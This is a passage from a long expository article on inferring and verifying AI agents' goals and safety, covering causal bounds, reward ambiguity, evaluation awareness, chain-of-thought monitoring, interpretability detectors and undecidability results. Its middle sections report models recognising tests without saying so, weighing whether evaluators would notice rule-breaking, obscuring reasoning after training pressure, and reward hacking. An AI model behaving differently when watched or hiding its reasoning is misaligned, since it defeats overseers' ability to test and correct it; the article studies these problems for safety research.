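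An observer with a more complicated causal graph needs a way to calculate such ranges. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) describes existing methods as highly fragmented and proposes a single trained model instead. The model takes a dataset, and possibly some structural assumptions, and returns a distribution covering every value of a causal quantity consistent with them. The method is for discrete variables. It estimates causal effects in general, but predicting a grounded agent's choice requires the same kind of calculation.

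The structural assumption must be true of the agent's internal model. Even if it is true of the world, that may not be enough, because a grounded agent can still believe in a hidden confounder that does not exist. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the agent about the structure so that it can update its model, but the observer then has to verify that the agent has done so.

### Whether real agents fit the description

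The bounds assume that one causal model and one utility explain everything the agent does. Bellot and colleagues cite a theorem by Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont that an agent behaves as if it had a causal model when its preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms of rationality. Whether a given agent satisfies those axioms is an empirical question. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review of research on people, warns that a person's judgements can each look consistent with a causal model even if no single model fits them all.

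In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models act on the beliefs they report, without needing to know the models' utility. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, for a choice of action. If the stated probability is the belief behind the choice, it should include everything the model knows about the diagnosis. Once that probability is known, the choice should therefore not help to predict the true diagnosis. The choices should also shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. In diagnostic tasks from four medical settings, the models' choices revealed information that their stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. This is some evidence that those models act approximately as rational agents with the beliefs they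 report. The evidence comes from ordinary diagnostic cases, and does not show that the same beliefs would guide the models after an intervention.

Some agents do not simply maximise expected utility. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a system whose developers train it never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility. An observer who ignored this rule could predict the wrong choice, but one who knew that the agent followed it could exclude those actions without using the bounds.

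The record must also show the agent sometimes taking each decision in each context, though the agent does not have to choose at random. Because the observer sees all the agent's inputs, adjusting for them then gives each decision's true effects. With doctors' records, hidden confounding often prevents this. If an agent never gives treatment 0, Manski's range for that treatment runs from 0 to 1, so the observer can never rule out treatment 0, even if treatment 1 has worked for 90% of patients at the relevant blood pressure.

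An agent that stops exploring may not be grounded. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a *steady state* in which an agent takes the action it considers best and the results fit its beliefs, which may still be wrong. The theorem would not apply to an agent that never gives treatment 0 because it wrongly believes that treatment is useless, even if its expectations about treatment 1 were correct.

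Bellot and colleagues list two further restrictions. Their formulas use exact probabilities, so an observer with a short record must also allow for sampling error. Their causal models have no loops, so the bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters. Treatment for septic shock involves such feedback, since a drug changes blood pressure, which influences the next dose.

### Asking the agent what it would do

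An observer could try to avoid these limits by asking the agent which treatment it would choose for patients on the second drug. Bellot and colleagues do not use such answers, because an agent's stated choice may not match what it later does.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training with feedback on behaviour alone cannot fully remove this doubt. In one of its examples, developers train an agent to answer questions about weather reports that include temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. They can check its answers about temperature but not about sunshine. An honest agent gives its best guess about the sunshine, while a different agent gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge to be true. Even if every evaluation during training is correct, both agents can get perfect scores, so training on behaviour alone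 may produce either one.

A question about patients on the second drug poses a similar problem as long as nobody can check the answer. The theorem rules out certainty, but it does not show that dishonest agents are likely. It also does not rule out training methods that favour honest agents over equally capable dishonest ones, whether by using information about an agent's internal workings or on some other basis.

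## Inferring an agent's goals from tests

Bellot and colleagues' bounds assume that the observer knows the agent's utility, and they may rule out nothing if the agent pursues an unknown proxy. Observers therefore often try to work out an agent's goals from its behaviour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the standard version of this problem, the observer has a record of the agent's choices and looks for the reward function that the agent is maximising. A *reward function* R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step in which action a takes the environment from state s to state s′. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero, so behaviour alone never determines the reward function.

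### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Excluding the zero reward still leaves many candidates. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no choice. Neither does *potential shaping*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. It gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and defines a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. The potential the agent gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses one step later, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

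Suppose a robot chooses at each step whether to spend the next step in room A or room B. Under R, it receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in B. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 |
| B to B | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

R rewards time spent in B. R′ rewards arriving in B, penalises leaving, and gives nothing for staying. Yet a robot with either reward goes to B and stays there, which is worth 10 if it starts in A. Worse plans also have the same value under both rewards. For example, moving back and forth between the rooms is worth about 5.3 under each.

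The difference can still matter if the environment gains a new state. Suppose engineers install an off switch in room B, and both robots get zero reward for switching off and from then on. The robot with R would give up 10 by switching off, so it avoids the switch, while the robot with R′ would give up nothing. No record of their movements between the two rooms could have shown which robot would accept being switched off.

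Tests can detect other changes to the reward only if the transition probabilities change. Suppose a drug cures half of patients, and an alternative treatment is always worth 0.4 to two agents. One agent values a cure at 1 and a failure at 0, and the other reverses these values. Both expect 0.5 from the drug, so both prescribe it. If an improved drug cures 90% of patients, the agent that values cures expects 0.9 and prescribes it, but the other expects 0.1 and chooses the alternative.

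| Change to the reward function | Best policy in the same environment | Best policy after transition probabilities change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping | Same | Same |
| Move reward between an action's possible results, keeping its average | Same | Can differ |
| Lower the reward for actions that are already inferior | Same | Can differ |

### Matching the data to its use

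Whether an ambiguity in the reward function does any harm depends on what the observer wants to use the function for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ambiguities remain for several kinds of data, even when the amount of data is unlimited. It then compares data sources and uses by their *invariances*, the changes to the reward function that leave the data or the result of the use unchanged. A data source is good enough for a use if every change to the reward function that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the result unchanged.

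By this standard, a record of optimal choices is enough to train a second agent for the same environment, because the recorded policy is optimal under every reward that fits the record. The record is not enough to train an agent for the hospital with the improved drug.

Comparisons between whole histories can contain information that choices do not. Suppose that in one history the robot starts in B and stays there, and in another it starts in A and moves to B for good. Under R both histories are worth 10, but under R′ the first is worth 0 and the second 10. The robot's behaviour never reveals this difference because the robot does not choose where it starts. An observer could learn of the difference by asking, but only if the answers are honest.

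### Separating goals from mistakes

Real agents also make mistakes, which makes their goals harder to infer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function combined with a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward function into a policy. An observer sees at most the policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

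A doctor who always chooses the treatment that saves more patients may want patients to live and be good at achieving what she wants. She may instead want them to die, but be so bad at pursuing that goal that she always does the opposite of what would achieve it. Or she may have no goal and be following fixed habits. All three explanations fit every choice she will ever make, so watching her longer cannot show which is correct.

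Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior does not solve the problem of inferring its goals. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. A planner and a reward function together produce the policy. A program for the pair can therefore be at most slightly shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
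2. The explanation "no goal, fixed habits" needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines. It is therefore almost as short as any explanation can be.
3. The same is true of a perfect planner whose reward is 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
4. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the doctor who fails to kill, adds only a few symbols to any explanation.

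A realistic account of the doctor's goals and biases is probably longer than these, because it includes information that her choices do not require.

The ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants to predict what the doctor will do. It becomes serious when someone combines the inferred goal with a better planner, for example by building an assistant to help her get what she wants. Depending on which explanation is used, that assistant will either save patients or kill them.

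Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain their data with laws and initial conditions, and one could construct absurd combinations of these that are just as short, yet simplicity seems to serve physics well. But physicists mainly need correct predictions, so an absurd combination that predicts the same data would do them no harm. An assistant also needs the right goal, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

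Another response is to accept the result and add assumptions about rationality. Assuming that the doctor does better than chance at achieving her goals rules out a doctor who tries to kill and fails. A common, stronger assumption is that an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If an agent picks the better of two actions 88% of the time, β times the difference in value is about 2. The difference could be 2 with β = 1, or 0.2 with β = 10, so the 88% rate can't distinguish a strong preference pursued carelessly from a weak one pursued carefully.

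In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the agent's planner from data instead of assuming its form. They still needed either some tasks with known rewards or an assumption that the agent was close to optimal. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong one, but the approximations that made it learnable worsened the results by more than learning improved them.

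### Tests that an agent can recognise

Testers can resolve some of these ambiguities by varying the environment. Offering the drug that cures 90% of patients would expose the agent that prefers failures, if it chooses in the test as it would in use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers agents that may choose differently when tested.

An *evaluation regime* is a finite testing procedure, together with the interactions that can occur under it. The agent may receive a signal correlated with being tested, such as a standard phrase in its instructions. With any such correlation, the agent can behave differently in tests, even if it does not understand that it is being tested. A hypothesis about the agent specifies how it would act after every possible interaction and signal. The *indistinguishability set* contains every hypothesis that gives each possible test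 result the same probability as the true hypothesis does.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The hypotheses under consideration include agents that respond to the signal.
- Two of these hypotheses agree on everything that can happen in the test but differ elsewhere.

No test under that regime can then determine which of the two hypotheses is correct. The probability of a test record is the product of the tester's probabilities for each input and the agent's probabilities for each action, averaged over the signals that occur during testing. Both hypotheses give the same action probabilities under those conditions, so every record is equally likely under both, and the two-model argument applies.

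The theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. The theorem proves only that the tests could not exclude a dangerous counterpart that would pass them too, not that a particular agent has one. The signal makes the assumption more plausible, because it lets the agent act differently in use on exactly the same task it met in testing. Without the signal, a tester might hope to rule this out by covering every kind of task the agent will meet.

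Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that must each reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid without touching lava. In every test layout, guardrails surround the bridge across the lava. In use, the guardrails are present only half the time. One agent always avoids lava, while the other takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails.

| Agent | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in use |
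|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Each test figure comes from 100,000 runs, and the dangerous agent did slightly better by chance. Santos-Grueiro also demonstrates the effect in a small language model. This shows that such systems can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

### What tests still establish

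A failed test is still informative. The agent that takes shortcuts fails in about 97% of the layouts without guardrails, so a single test on such a layout would probably have exposed it, while another 100,000 runs with guardrails would not. Testers therefore learn more by changing or removing possible signals than by repeating the same test, although they may not know all the signals.

Passing also puts an upper bound on how often an agent fails within the tested regime, provided the sample is large enough to detect rare failures. Santos-Grueiro stresses that the theorem does not make tests useless or imply that an agent that passes is deceptive. An agent that relies on guardrails to find its way, and falls into the lava by mistake without them, could pass the same tests.

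If tests closely resemble use, they also limit how differently the agent can behave in the two. Let I be the *mutual information* between what the agent observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how much its observations reveal about that. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any behaviour can differ between testing and use by at most

√(2I)

Suppose tests and use are equally common, and the agent can tell them apart only by a signal that is right 51% of the time. Then I is about 0.0002 nats, and the probabilities can differ by at most two percentage points. If the signal is right 75% of the time, the limit rises to about 51 percentage points.

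This gives testers a reason to make tests realistic, but the guarantee is weak for rare disasters. A difference of two percentage points would allow an action that never occurs in testing to occur in one of every 50 decisions in use. Testers must also limit the information available to the best possible guesser, because one program's failure to tell tests from use does not show that a more capable agent would fail too.

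### Whether current systems recognise tests

Developers' reports show that some current AI systems respond to signs of testing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe Anthropic's audit of its language model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported this finding. OpenAI has published examples in which one of its experimental models, during tests designed by the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote about what its evaluators could see. In one, it considered whether they would notice that it had run code against instructions.

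These cases show that the signal exists, but not how accurate it is or how often it changes what a model does. They also show why testers want to know a model's reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If a model wrote "this is a test, so I will behave", a tester could read it.

Training can make a model's written reasoning misleading as evidence of its goals. If developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to stop mentioning a behaviour while continuing to do it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second such incident. Even keeping penalties away from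 the reasoning may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment in which a model was penalised for using the phrase "ground truth" in its final output, but not in its reasoning. The phrase almost disappeared from its reasoning too, but the model kept reading the answer from a variable with that name.

More capable models may also write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

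### Looking inside the agent

Santos-Grueiro agrees in principle that the theorem, which concerns only behaviour, does not apply to a tester who can examine the agent's internal workings. A language model's *activations* are the numbers it computes on the way to an output. If two hypotheses predict the same actions in a test but different activations, recording the activations can distinguish them.

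Observing a difference is not always enough. In the lava example, both agents might represent the guardrails internally, one to avoid bumping into them and the other to decide whether to take a shortcut. A tester with access to the internals could erase this representation while the guardrails are in view. If this makes the agent take the shortcut, the representation controls its choice of route. This experiment doesn't require a test that looks like real use. However, it may put the agent in a state that never occurs naturally, so what it does next may not show what it would do in real use.

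The ambiguity between planner and reward is harder to remove by inspecting the agent's internals. Inspection could help if the agent stored its goal separately from its method of pursuing it, but the tester would need evidence that a given internal pattern represents the goal. A pattern that appears when the agent saves patients could represent a goal, a prediction or a habit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit used one of the newer tools for reading activations. One language model turns an activation into a text description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward true descriptions, so a description could help the reconstruction and still mislead a human reader. Even so, in a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better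 than those using the comparison methods.

Simpler tools look for one kind of behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by cheating, and describes detectors that detect this signal as the model runs. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

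Even an unreliable detector can provide evidence that repeated tests cannot. Suppose a tester thinks an agent is equally likely to be safe or to have a hidden response to the test signal. Further clean results from the same test regime leave the probability of a hidden response at 50%, no matter how many there are. If a detector finds 80% of hidden responses and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe agents, a clean reading lowers that probability to 18%, and an alarm raises it to 89%. These figures assume that the detector's error rates apply to this agent. Researchers often estimate such rates on models they have deliberately made to misbehave, and a model that misbehaves for other reasons may have different activations.

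Lindsey says that Anthropic's tools for monitoring activations are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although the company already uses such monitors in production. The team has also moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. For now, internal evidence can make a hidden response to testing more or less probable, but it cannot rule one out.

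## Computational limits on checking an agent's program

Even if a tester could read an agent's entire program, working out what the program will do can be impossible in general, and for programs with limited memory it can take longer than anyone could wait. The obstacle is computation, because the code would already contain any hidden response to a test signal and the tester would not need to observe the agent further.

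### From the halting problem to harmful actions

A program *halts* on an input if it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Any proposed procedure would be wrong about a program that applies the procedure to the program's own code and then does the opposite, running for ever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if it is "never halts".

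*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this result to harm. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly, from any agent's program, whether the agent will ever take a harmful action, such as ordering a fatal dose.

1. Take any program M and any input w.
2. Write an agent that runs M on w internally, and orders the fatal dose if that run ever stops.
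3. The agent is safe exactly when M never halts on w.
4. The checker's verdict on the agent would therefore settle whether M halts. Since this works for every M and w, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. The proof is similar. A program that runs forever without output either has the property or lacks it, and there is another program q for which the opposite is true. An agent can be built to silently run M on w and then behave like q. If M never halts, the agent behaves like the silent program, and otherwise it behaves like q. Deciding whether the agent has the property would again settle whether M halts.

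Although the theorem rules out a single procedure that always finishes and is right about every program, it may still be possible to prove that a particular agent is safe. If an agent's code contains no instruction that could order a drug, and the agent cannot add one, its safety can be proved in one line. A checker can also avoid mistakes by sometimes answering "don't know". Linux has a checker of this kind for small programs that extend its core. It accepts only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

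Some individual programs are also hard to check. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an agent that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Its program is short and easy to read, but the agent is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture has no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the agent would pass any test of practical length.

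### Which claims evidence can confirm

Running a program for long enough will reveal that it is unsafe, if it is, but can never prove that it is safe. Pérez-Acle examines this asymmetry for three requirements. A *certificate* is a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time, such as the number of steps after which a program takes the forbidden action. The table shows, for each requirement, whether an error-free system of certificates could cover every program that breaks it, and whether one could cover every program that meets it.

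| Requirement | Every violation | Every compliant program |
|---|---|---|
| Never take the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A program can leak a secret by publishing a report for one value of the secret and nothing for the other. An observer may be unable to confirm the leak, because they cannot tell whether the missing report is slow or will never come.

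Any correct system of safety certificates also fails to certify some safe program that is not much longer than the system's own checking code. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. A correct system can never certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was about 940 characters longer than its checker. Someone who knows that the checker is correct can see that the program is safe and could add it to the programs the system certifies, but the enlarged system would then fail to certify a different safe program.

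These theorems assume unlimited time and memory. If a program may run for only T steps, a checker can run it for T steps and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict the checker reaches before the program's T steps run out is wrong.

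Real computers have finite memory, so every such question about them is decidable in principle. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations, so if it is still running after 2^m steps, it must have repeated one. With 100 bits, 2^m is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

Programs that defeat a checker may be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones. A 128-step test missed none at any length, excluding programs whose status remained unresolved. This is good evidence that programs that defeat a checker are rare among random programs, but agents are not random programs. If developers keep revising an agent until it passes a test, they may end up with one that delays its violations until after the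 test.

### Claims about alignment as a whole

Several recent papers draw broader conclusions from such theorems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a general AI system. The argument combines Rice's theorem with two results about finite systems.

- For one finite system, the question is decidable but can be *PSPACE-hard*. This means that it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Computer scientists believe that such problems have no polynomial-time solution.
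- For all finite systems at once, a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no procedure can even list every requirement that holds in all of them.

The theorems are sound, but the conclusion about general AI does not follow. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that a general system must be able to carry out any computation, and infers that it cannot be certified as safe. But a class of programs can be undecidable even though many of its members are easy to verify. An agent could run any computation internally and still send every action through a fixed piece of code that blocks the forbidden one. If nothing the agent computes can alter that code, a short proof shows that the agent never takes the forbidden action.

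Gumbau Mezquita also considers agents that rewrite themselves, and proves that for some rules of self-modification, no procedure can always decide whether a rewrite leaves a program's safety status unchanged. The paper then concludes that even for a program known to be safe, no procedure can decide whether its next version will be. The paper's own example contradicts this conclusion. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and each rewrite produces a program that gives an output for at most one input. The next version of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so the answer is known in advance. The theorem holds in this example only because the checker does not know whether the current version is safe.

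Other rules of self-modification do create the problem that the paper describes. For example, a harmless program might print the code of M, and its next version might run M and cause harm if M halts. But such cases do not support the paper's claim that only systems that have stopped changing can have lasting certificates. A learning agent can keep updating its predictions forever while the code that blocks the forbidden action stays the same, and one proof then covers every version.

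Yao (2025) states in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying an agent's safety is *coNP-complete* if the agent is flexible enough. For problems of this type, a "no" answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence, in this case one input that leads to harm, but a "yes" answer may have no short proof. A standard construction makes this hardness plausible by using an agent that causes harm exactly when its yes-or-no inputs satisfy a given logical formula. The agent is safe only if no combination of inputs satisfies the formula, and no known method can establish this efficiently for every formula.

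Yao states that checking remains hard when some error is tolerable. This holds for a checker that must never be wrong or must find extremely rare failures. But if the tolerance is a share of inputs, and testers can draw inputs from the right distribution, about 300 random tests without a failure are enough for a tolerance of 1% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

The paper's broader claims are weaker. Yao argues that safe machine learning is a contradiction, because developers use learning when they cannot write down all the rules, yet need all the rules to produce good training examples. But people can often label examples correctly without stating a rule, as they do with photographs of cats. Yao also argues that safe policies have zero volume among all possible policies, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. This would matter if developers picked policies at random,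 but a designer who blocks the forbidden action reaches a safe policy deliberately.

Neural networks are also hard to check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites proofs that checking even simple properties is NP-complete for a common type of network and harder still for one idealised form of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Großmann considers general guarantees infeasible for open-ended use, but notes that the proofs concern the worst case and that particular restricted systems may be easy to verify.

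### Building agents from a checkable class

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept Rice's theorem and propose that developers avoid arbitrary programs. Developers would instead build agents from components with proven properties, combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. Most importantly, every agent would be certain to halt. If an agent's input also has a fixed length of L bits, a checker can run the agent on all 2^L inputs and use a *judge function* to decide whether each output is acceptable.

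The fixed input length is essential, although Melo and colleagues emphasise halting. Suppose an agent takes an input of any length n, runs M for n steps, and causes harm if M has stopped by then. This agent always halts, but it is safe on all inputs only if M never halts, so whether such agents are safe is still undecidable. A learning agent's input includes everything it has observed so far, so fixing the input length also requires a limit on the agent's lifetime or memory.

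Checking every input is rarely practical. The vasopressin program used 14 changing measurements. If each has four possible levels, one hour's readings are 28 bits, and a computer that checks a billion inputs a second can check every possible combination in less than a second. With 256 levels per measurement, the input is 112 bits and the check takes about 10¹⁷ years. Even with only four levels, a decision based on 24 hours of readings has about 10²⁰² possible inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting agents to around 2⁸⁰ states, but visiting them all at a billion states a second would take 38 million years.

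They also propose a method that takes less computation, in which the judge function checks each output while the agent is in use and replaces any unacceptable output with an acceptable default. This guarantees that the final output satisfies the judge function, even if nobody understands the agent. But someone has to write a judge function that can identify harm. Checking a dose against a limit is easy, but deciding whether it will kill a particular patient requires predicting that patient's response. The method also needs an acceptable default for every input, and there may be no harmless option for a patient in septic shock.

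Agents that act repeatedly pose a further difficulty. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent can run forever if it calls a model in a loop, even when the model itself always halts, and that approving each output separately does not cover the whole loop. They recommend a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This makes the agent's behaviour finite, but the judge function must assess whole sequences of actions, because actions that are safe individually can be harmful together. For example, several safe doses can add up to a fatal one.

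Gumbau Mezquita objects that the restriction only moves the difficulty, since a guarantee for one finite system does not extend to all of them. This objection matters to a developer who wants a single procedure for every future system, but a hospital that installs one known program on one known machine needs a guarantee only for that system.

### Planning when the state is hidden

The difficulty can come from the environment as well as from complicated programs, even if the environment is finite and the checker knows its exact probabilities. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state. After each action it receives an observation, such as a blood pressure reading, whose probability depends on the hidden state. The agent must therefore base its decisions on its whole history of actions and observations.

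Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no procedure can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy with no time limit reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold. They proved the same for avoiding a bad state, for average reward and for discounted reward.

The proof again relies on the halting problem. The agent's actions must spell out a record of a program running until it stops, and the environment leads to the goal only if the record appears correct. Surprisingly, an environment with a fixed number of states can check records of any length. This requires testing whether two blocks of actions, of lengths n and m, are equally long, even when they are too long for the environment to count.

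1. In one test, the environment secretly picks one of the two blocks at random and tosses two coins for each action in it. The chance that all land heads is (4⁻ⁿ + 4⁻ᵐ)/2.
2. In the other test, it tosses one coin for each action in both blocks. The chance that all land heads is 2^−(n+m).
3. If both blocks have length 3, each chance is 1/64. If the lengths are 3 and 4, the first chance is 25% higher than the second. More coins per action make the difference larger.

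The environment needs to store only which test it is running and whether any coin has landed tails. Combining many such tests can make success very likely for an agent that keeps repeating a correct record, and very unlikely for any other agent. If the program never halts, there is no correct record, so every policy almost always fails. An algorithm that could even roughly estimate the best success rate would therefore solve the halting problem.

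| Question about a known, finite environment | Computational cost |
|---|---|
| How well does a given policy with finite memory perform? | Polynomial in the number of combined states of agent and environment |
| Can any policy reach a value within T steps, if the state is visible? | Polynomial |
| The same, if the state is hidden | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, if the agent observes nothing at all | NP-complete |
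| Can any policy avoid a bad state for ever with certainty, if the state is hidden? | Decidable, with exponential time in the worst case |
| Can any policy do so with probability above a threshold? | Undecidable |

The entries for T steps assume that T is no larger than the number of states. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the PSPACE result in 1987. With two actions and two observations, a 10-step plan involves about a million possible histories, and a 50-step plan about 10³⁰. Whether an agent can avoid a bad state with certainty is decidable because the agent only has to track which states are possible, and there are finitely many sets of possible states.

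Discounting helps if an approximate answer is enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 99% of the one before, the rewards after step 917 add at most 0.01 to the total. A planner can ignore those steps, but planning for the first 917 may still be infeasible.

If an agent does not know its environment but has a list of possible ones and a probability for each, choosing the best way to learn is a planning problem in a POMDP. In the lever example, the hidden state is whether the agent is in world H or world F, and its observations may reveal which. However, the proof of undecidability uses hidden states that keep changing, so it does not automatically apply when the only unknown is which of a few fixed environments is real.

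The table shows that a checker can routinely evaluate one particular agent with a small memory in a known environment, although finding the best policy, or proving that none is good enough, can be impossible. The computation becomes impractical when the agent's memory is large, because each additional bit doubles the number of combined states of the agent and environment.

### Machine-checked proofs of real software

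Software engineers do not need a procedure that works for every program, and their ability to prove particular programs correct has grown quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort, but this work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

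The proofs cover 239 small programs that developers use to test the libraries with random inputs. They show that each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for every input under 64 megabytes. There are about 2 to the power of 537 million such inputs, too many to test, but a proof covers them all at once by using the structure of the code. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq, a program that mechanically checks every step, verified them, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

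This does not conflict with Rice's theorem. Programmers usually write code that works for reasons they can explain, and a proof can follow those reasons. Claude could also patch bugs that would have made a property false. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of some programs that Claude could not prove.

A proof shows only that a program meets a written specification under a model of the machine that runs it. Here the model assumed a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor with fixed memory and a simplified version of Linux. The libraries may still have bugs that the specification does not cover or that appear only under other conditions. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the method but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs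 become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification and model. Their company sells verification services, but their point holds because a proof depends on both the specification and the model.

Proofs of this kind could be very useful for a learning agent. A developer might prove that a vasopressin program never orders more than a set dose, whatever patient data it receives and however it updates itself, which testing could not establish.

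A proof that the program reduces deaths would also need premises about how patients respond to the drug. In the first section's example, two causal models fit the same records. The code would be the same whether the drug or the illness caused the deaths, so no proof from the code alone could show which model was true.

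## Safety bounds that assume the true environment is among those considered

A *guardrail* is a program that checks each of an agent's actions before the agent takes it. A guardrail that does not know which theory of the environment is true can list many theories, weight them by how well they have predicted the evidence, and block any action that is dangerous according to a plausible theory. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on the probability of harm with this kind of guardrail. The bounds assume that the true theory is on the list, a condition called *realizability*.

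### Why evidence rarely turns against the true theory

Each theory assigns a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to any proposed action. The guardrail starts with a *prior* probability for each theory. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that theory assigned to the observation, then rescales the results to sum to one. These are the *posterior* probabilities.

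A guardrail that averages the theories' predictions of harm can underestimate the danger. If ten theories are equally plausible, and the true one predicts certain death while the other nine predict no harm, the average is 10%. A safe guardrail must guard against harms that only a minority of theories predict, so it matters how far unlucky observations can lower the true theory's posterior probability.

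Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and gives heads a probability of 50%, while the other theories all give it 80%. Heads would lower the true theory's posterior to 0.065, and tails would raise it to 0.217. The reciprocals of these posteriors are 15.4 and 4.6, and their average is 10, the reciprocal of the prior. The general proof uses this equality.

1. Let W be one divided by the true theory's posterior. Let p(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to an observation z, and m(z) the average probability that all the theories give it, weighted by their posteriors. If z occurs, W is multiplied by m(z)/p(z).
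2. Since z occurs with probability p(z), the expected multiplier is the sum of p(z) × m(z)/p(z), or simply the sum of m(z), which is at most 1. W therefore never rises on average.
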